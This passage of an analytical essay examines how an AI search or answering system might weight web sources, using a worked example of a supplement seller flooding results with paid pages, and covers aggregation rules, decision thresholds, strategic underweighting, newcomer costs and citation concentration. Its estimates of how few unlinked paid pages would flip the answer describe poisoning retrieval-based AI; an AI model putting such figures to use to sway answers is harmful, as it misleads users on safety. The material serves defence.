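Now suppose the system checks where the pages came from. Four of the favourable pages rewrite a single press release from the seller. Two are posts by forum accounts that appeared on the same day and praise only this brand. The seventh is on a site with a bought badge. The rule ignores the badge because honest and dishonest sites buy it equally often. All three groups may profit from the answer, so each group gets the ratio for an interested source, 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the probability that whoever is behind the group is reliable. The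 two unfavourable pages come from a drug regulator and an independent review of the studies.

| Evidence | Assumed reliability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Four pages from one press release | ρ = 0.3 | 1.43 for "safe" |
| Two linked forum accounts | ρ = 0.2 | 1.25 for "safe" |
| One site with a bought badge | ρ = 0.3 | 1.43 for "safe" |
| Regulator | right 95% of the time | 19 against |
| Independent review | right 85% of the time | 5.7 against |

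The favourable groups together multiply the odds by about 2.6, and the other two pages divide them by about 108:

odds of "safe" = 2.6 / 108 ≈ 0.024

The probability of "safe" is now 0.02. If the review merely repeats the regulator's conclusion, it adds nothing, and the probability is 0.12.

Three corrections produce this reversal. Counting the seven favourable pages as three votes lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.70. Giving the regulator and the review their higher reliabilities lowers it to 0.11, and treating the favourable groups as interested sources lowers it to 0.02.

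### Twenty more paid pages

The seller now pays for twenty more favourable pages. Their effect depends on whether the rule recognises that they belong together:

| How the rule treats the twenty pages | Factor on the odds | Probability of "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| As more copies of the press release | 1 | 0.02 |
| As one new group, ρ = 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.03 |
| Fifteen as one group and five as separate sources, ρ = 0.3 | 8.5 | 0.17 |
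| As twenty separate sources, ρ = 0.1 | 8.2 | 0.16 |
| As twenty separate sources, ρ = 0.3 | about 1,250 | 0.97 |

Low trust in each page is therefore not enough protection. At ρ = 0.3, eleven pages that the rule fails to link are enough to push "safe" above even odds, and the vendor described earlier sold 13 posts for $14. Wu warns that adding log-odds can produce any level of confidence, given enough supposedly independent assertions.

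Wu compares it with an older rule called noisy-OR, in which each supporting source adds less as confidence grows:

probability = 1 − product of (1 − q) over the supporting sources

Here q is the chance that one source is enough to establish the claim. Wu writes that volume alone can never raise the probability under this rule to 1, but it can come very close. Even when q is 0.1, twenty pages give a probability of 0.88, and the rule cannot count the regulator's warning against them.

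The cap from the earlier coordination formula works better. With a 5% chance that one party controls all the favourable pages, their combined ratio can't exceed 20, so the probability of "safe" can't rise above 0.16. It could pass even odds only if the system estimated the chance of common control at below 1 in 108. However, the cap also limits what 27 honest pharmacists can establish until someone shows that they are independent.

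### Which assumptions matter most

The next table goes back to the original nine pages and changes the assumptions:

| Change | Probability of "safe" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| One payer is behind all seven favourable pages, ρ = 0.3 | 0.01 |
| The rule counts each favourable page separately | 0.08 |
| ρ is 0.6 for every favourable group | 0.13 |
| Both of the previous two | 0.85 |
| The regulator is right only 80% of the time | 0.10 |
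| The regulator is right 80% of the time and the review repeats it | 0.39 |
| The search misses the regulator's page | 0.31 |
| The search misses the regulator's page and the review | 0.72 |
| "Safe" starts at 90% instead of 50% | 0.18 |

No single wrong number in this table takes the answer past even odds, but two together can. Failing to group the pages does little harm if the rule assigns each one little credibility, and assigning them too much credibility does little harm if the rule groups them correctly. Making both mistakes gives a probability of 0.85.

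The search results matter most, because if the system finds neither the regulator nor the review, even careful weighting of the remaining pages gives the wrong answer. A second search for the supplement's dangers would probably help more than a better estimate of ρ.

### From a probability to an action

A probability of 0.12 could justify a warning, a referral to a pharmacist or, on a trivial question, a plain answer. The choice depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose that wrongly telling someone the supplement is safe costs 100 units of harm, a needless warning costs 1, and sending the person to a pharmacist costs 0.1. With p for the probability of "safe", the expected costs are:

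say "safe": 100 × (1 − p)

warn: p

refer to a pharmacist: 0.1

The system should warn if p is below 0.1, say "safe" only if p is above 0.999, and otherwise refer. In the example, it should warn at 0.02 but refer at 0.12, so its response depends on whether the review is independent of the regulator. Even the naive vote's 0.99 is too low for the system to tell the user that the supplement is safe.

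The thresholds depend on the question. If the user asks whether the capsules are easy to swallow, either mistake might carry a penalty of 1 and an unresolved answer a penalty of 0.3. The system can then give a plain answer when the probability that they are easy to swallow is above 0.7 or below 0.3, and show the disagreement in between. It should describe where each side of the disagreement comes from, such as a claim that appears in the seller's press release and pages based on it but is disputed by an independent tester. Reporting "seven sources against two" would favor the seller by counting pages that repeat the press release as separate sources. The penalty for a false alarm should be far higher than 1 when a needless warning could lead someone to stop taking a prescribed heart drug.

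Wu proposes a similar rule with two thresholds, but the system that produced the paper's results has only one. Wu makes no claim about how much abstaining helps, and the test data left out every case in which nobody could determine the answer.

The system should also consider how much a liar would gain. In the earlier example, being believed about blood thinners was worth $6,000 to the seller. If about $12 of unlinked posts could raise the probability of "safe" above 50%, the system shouldn't rely on a calculation that counts those posts separately, however confident the result looks. It should look for evidence the seller can't easily buy, such as the regulator's database, fetched directly from its known address, or the registered results of a trial. A seller can pay to influence regulators and trials too, but that usually costs much more and carries a greater risk of exposure.

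Abstaining can also serve a payer, who may only want to create doubt. With the costs above, five unlinked pages at ρ = 0.3 raise the probability from 0.02 to 0.12, which changes the answer from a warning to a referral. A referral should therefore still mention the regulator's warning and tell the user not to take the supplement before asking.

### Why a designer might deliberately underweight a signal

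Signals such as links, unlike the badge in the example, can remain informative even though some sites game them. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that a designer can do better by committing to give such a signal less weight than current data support.

Their model resembles the earlier one for links, except that the reward for gaming is now the weight that the designer gives the signal. The designer multiplies the observed signal by the weight, adds a constant and tries to match the natural level, which stands for the site's true quality. Suppose natural levels and gaming abilities vary equally and are unrelated. With the best constant, the average squared error is:

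error = (1 − weight)² + weight⁴

The first term is the loss from ignoring real differences between sites. The second is the loss from rewarding gaming, and it grows quickly as the weight increases because a higher weight both encourages gaming and increases its effect on the score.

| Weight | How the designer arrives at it | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the signal | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | Chooses the best weight in advance | 0.29 |
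| 0.68 | Keeps refitting to new data until the weight settles | 0.32 |
| 1 | Fits the weight to data from before anyone gamed the signal | 1.00 |

A weight of 0.68 fits the data best, so lowering it slightly does almost no direct harm. The lower weight also discourages some gaming, which makes the signal more informative.

The lower weight is hard to maintain. When it is set at 0.59, sites game the signal less, so the new data seem to justify a weight of 0.74. An engineer who retrains the ranking on those data will raise the weight, and the gaming will return. Competition also pushes the weight up. A dominant search engine can influence how much sites game the signal, but a small AI company can't, so it does best by using the signal as fully as its data allow. If every company does this, they all get the less accurate result.

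In this example, committing to the lower weight reduces the error by only 9%. When quality and gaming ability are unrelated, the best weight is always at least about 79% of the weight that refitting would produce. The benefit can be much larger when the worst sites also game the signal most, as may be true of sellers who buy reviews. A higher weight may be better if the designer values the behaviour that the signal encourages, such as publishing corrections.

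*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the argument to several signals. An intermediary combines them into one score, and the decision-maker sees only that score. Compared with what the data justify, the best score underweights some signals, particularly those on which sites differ most in their ability to cheat, and overweights others so that it is still right on average. The decision-maker is better off without the separate signals, because anyone who saw them would be tempted to undo the underweighting. A retrieval system could likewise give its language model one credibility score per site instead of a list of links, ages and badges.

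Again, the gain may be small. In one of Ball's examples, two signals are equally informative, but sites differ twice as much in their ability to distort the second. Ball's equations give weights of about 0.34 and 0.28 if the decision-maker sees both signals. The best score changes these to 0.35 and 0.27, which lowers the average squared error only from 0.377 to 0.376. Ball also proves that several signals together, like the single measure discussed earlier, become less useful as the stakes for the sender rise.

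### What newcomers pay

A rule that starts newcomers at low trust disadvantages the honest ones because other people keep changing their names. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models an online community whose members meet at random and can cooperate or exploit each other. A member with a bad record can return under a new name without penalty. Cooperation survives if newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established members who sometimes exploit them, because anyone who changes names must then go through this again.

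When members occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement in a large community does noticeably better. The loss is modest overall. If a tenth of the members leave each round and others replace them, the community gets this share of the benefit of full cooperation:

1 − 0.1 / (2 − 0.1) ≈ 0.95

Newcomers lose out, and established members gain part of what the newcomers lose. On the web, readers also lose out if a new site is the first to report a danger.

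A new site could wait a long time to earn a high score. Under the beta reputation system described earlier, it needs 18 confirmed reports without an error to reach 0.95. If only one in ten of its articles can be checked, it must publish about 180. A supplement seller may be able to pay for 180 articles more easily than a retired pharmacist can write them at weekends.

Entry fees have the same problem. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, money matters a hundred times as much to poor members as to rich ones, so a fee that deters the rich from misbehaving and then rejoining keeps the poor out. A retrieval system that required an expensive domain or a large deposit would favour companies over volunteers.

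Their own remedy is an identifier that each person can obtain only once per community. An intermediary checks the person's real identity and signs the identifier without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The owner can stay anonymous but can't escape a bad record by taking another name, so others can trust a newcomer from the start. This would help against one person with a thousand accounts, but not against a company that pays a thousand people, each with a valid identifier.

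### Who loses reach

Weighting sources by type can shut out small outlets before anyone judges their articles. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon give established news a weight of 0.75 and unknown sources 0.35. An established outlet's article with a similarity of only 0.4 to the question scores 0.30. An article from a village newspaper that the system doesn't recognise needs a similarity of 0.86 to beat it.

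Feedback can widen this gap. In one test of a system that adjusts its weights after each question, the weight for government pages rose from 0.90 to 0.995 over ten questions. The weights for blogs and unknown sources didn't change, because no such pages reached the top five and the system got no feedback on them. The feedback was simulated, but any system that learns only from pages it already ranks highly will have this problem.

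In some places, AI search tools already give local outlets a smaller share of results than search engines do. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared three search engines and four language models on queries about 1,901 events in nine countries. For people searching from their own country in its main language, an average of 41.3% of the news outlets the search engines returned were domestic. The models' shares were 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. Countries with more registered websites generally had higher domestic shares. The models tested were older, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so current products may do better or worse.

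Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, compared AI citations with visits to news sites in up to 76 countries. In the median country, citations were 1.23 to 2.08 times as concentrated on a few outlets as visits were, depending on the AI system. If all search traffic passed through Google's AI Overviews and followed their citations, the concentration of US news ownership would rise by 33.3%, compared with the 9.9% rise from the merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery. The 33.3% figure is hypothetical, since nobody has shown that readers will follow the citations.

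In contrast, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that AI search engines spread their citations over websites slightly more evenly than traditional ones. The results can both be right, because the earlier study compares AI citations with visits to news sites, while this one compares them with search results of all kinds. Neither study isolates the effect of credibility weights, but they show how unevenly citations may already be distributed. A rule that rewards fame or a long record would probably favour established sources further.

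### Who sets the weights

Someone has to choose which sites to trust at the start, and that choice is partly political. A weight of 0.90 for government pages seems reasonable for a drug regulator, but the same weight could also go to a ministry that denies an epidemic. Carragher found that when people asked questions in their country's own language, AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic. Russia and China accounted for most of a related difference between native-language and English questions. Giving official sources a high weight in every language could make this worse.

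Scoring sites by topic, suggested earlier as a defence against paid sources, also answers part of this objection. A retired pharmacist's site could earn a high weight on drug interactions without being famous, and a local newspaper could earn one on its own council. A ministry could be reliable on tax deadlines and unreliable on epidemics. But newcomers would wait even longer because there would be too little data on each topic.

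Designers can also give unfamiliar sources a chance to be read without giving them much power to change the answer. The system could reserve one of ten places for an unfamiliar source and check a random sample of the pages it ranks low. An unfamiliar page would have a likelihood ratio near 1, so it couldn't overturn the regulator's warning, but it might point to a trial or document that the system can check. A newcomer whose claims hold up would then gain trust without first becoming popular. The seller could also try to win the reserved place, but would gain little unless its claims passed the check.

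Publishing the weights would let outsiders challenge them. Disclosure is compatible with deliberate underweighting, since Frankel and Kartik, like Ball, assume that the people being scored know the rule. In Ball's version, the decision-maker doesn't see the separate signals, but the formula can be public. A company could therefore publish its weights, show each publisher its own score and offer an appeal, while its language model received only the totals. A seller could still use a sharp published threshold to work out exactly how many links to buy, so gradual weights are safer.

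Outside audits can then test whether the published rule has the promised effects. Kerche and colleagues did this by asking the same questions from different countries and in different languages. For GPT, however, they could see only the sources it cited, not those it had retrieved and left out. They report that the European Union designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026, which requires OpenAI to assess the risks in how it selects sources and lets approved researchers request data. Those researchers would need lists of the retrieved pages as well as the citations to find out which outlets the weights exclude.
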